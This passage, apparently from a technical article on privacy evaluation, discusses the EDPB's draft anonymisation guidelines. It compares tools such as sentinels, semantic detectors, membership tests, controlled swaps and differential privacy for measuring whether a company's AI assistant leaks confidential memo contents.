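EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a draft, come closer to a controlled test. The public consultation runs until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). When nobody can trace how an inference about a person arose, the guidelines suggest producing the supposedly anonymous data twice, once from the full dataset and once without that person's records. If the inference works equally well both times, it came from the wider population and isn't evidence that the data fails to be anonymous. For example, someone might infer from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the statement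 still isn't personal data about Connor.

This standard is sensible, but one pair of outputs can't show whether a language model meets it, because two training runs can differ by chance. A developer would need repeated runs or many people's records, with random assignment. The exemption for general patterns suits personal privacy better than business secrets, because a company may well want to hide a pattern, such as a rise in emails about redundancy.

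The EDPB guidelines take into account whether someone can tell which of their inferences are correct. In one example, someone infers the salaries of all employees in a large organization but gets only one right and can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't consider that a violation. By the same reasoning, ten answers that an observer can confidently identify as leaks matter more than a slightly higher average.

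### Combining the tools

The table shows what each tool could add to an evaluation of the manufacturer's assistant.

| Tool | What it can establish | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Someone copied a particular string | Any leak that omits or alters the string |
| Semantic detector | An answer discloses a fact that the staff have described | Hints, and facts that nobody listed |
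| Membership test | A model trained on a particular text or collection | Facts that the model learned from other wording |
| Controlled swap | The secret changes the answers in a way that an observer can read | Stronger observers, and other secrets or questions |
| Differential privacy | No observer can exceed a stated limit | General patterns, and secrets spread over many records |

The swap test belongs before launch, because the staff can't swap memos at random once real customers depend on the answers. It can also help them calibrate the detectors they will use afterwards. A semantic detector that looks for news of the Leeds closure shouldn't flag an answer when the York memo was in the prompt, so the staff can use those trials to measure its false-positive rate on realistic answers. They can treat the trials in which an observer confidently and correctly chose Leeds as likely leaks,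 and check how many each detector catches.

They can put a reference number in both memos and measure the sentinel's true-positive rate on the same set. If the sentinel logs no matches once the assistant is live, they can use that rate with the 3/*n* rule to set a rough limit on leaks of every kind that the observer could recognize. They can't set any limit this way if the reference appears in none of the likely leaks.
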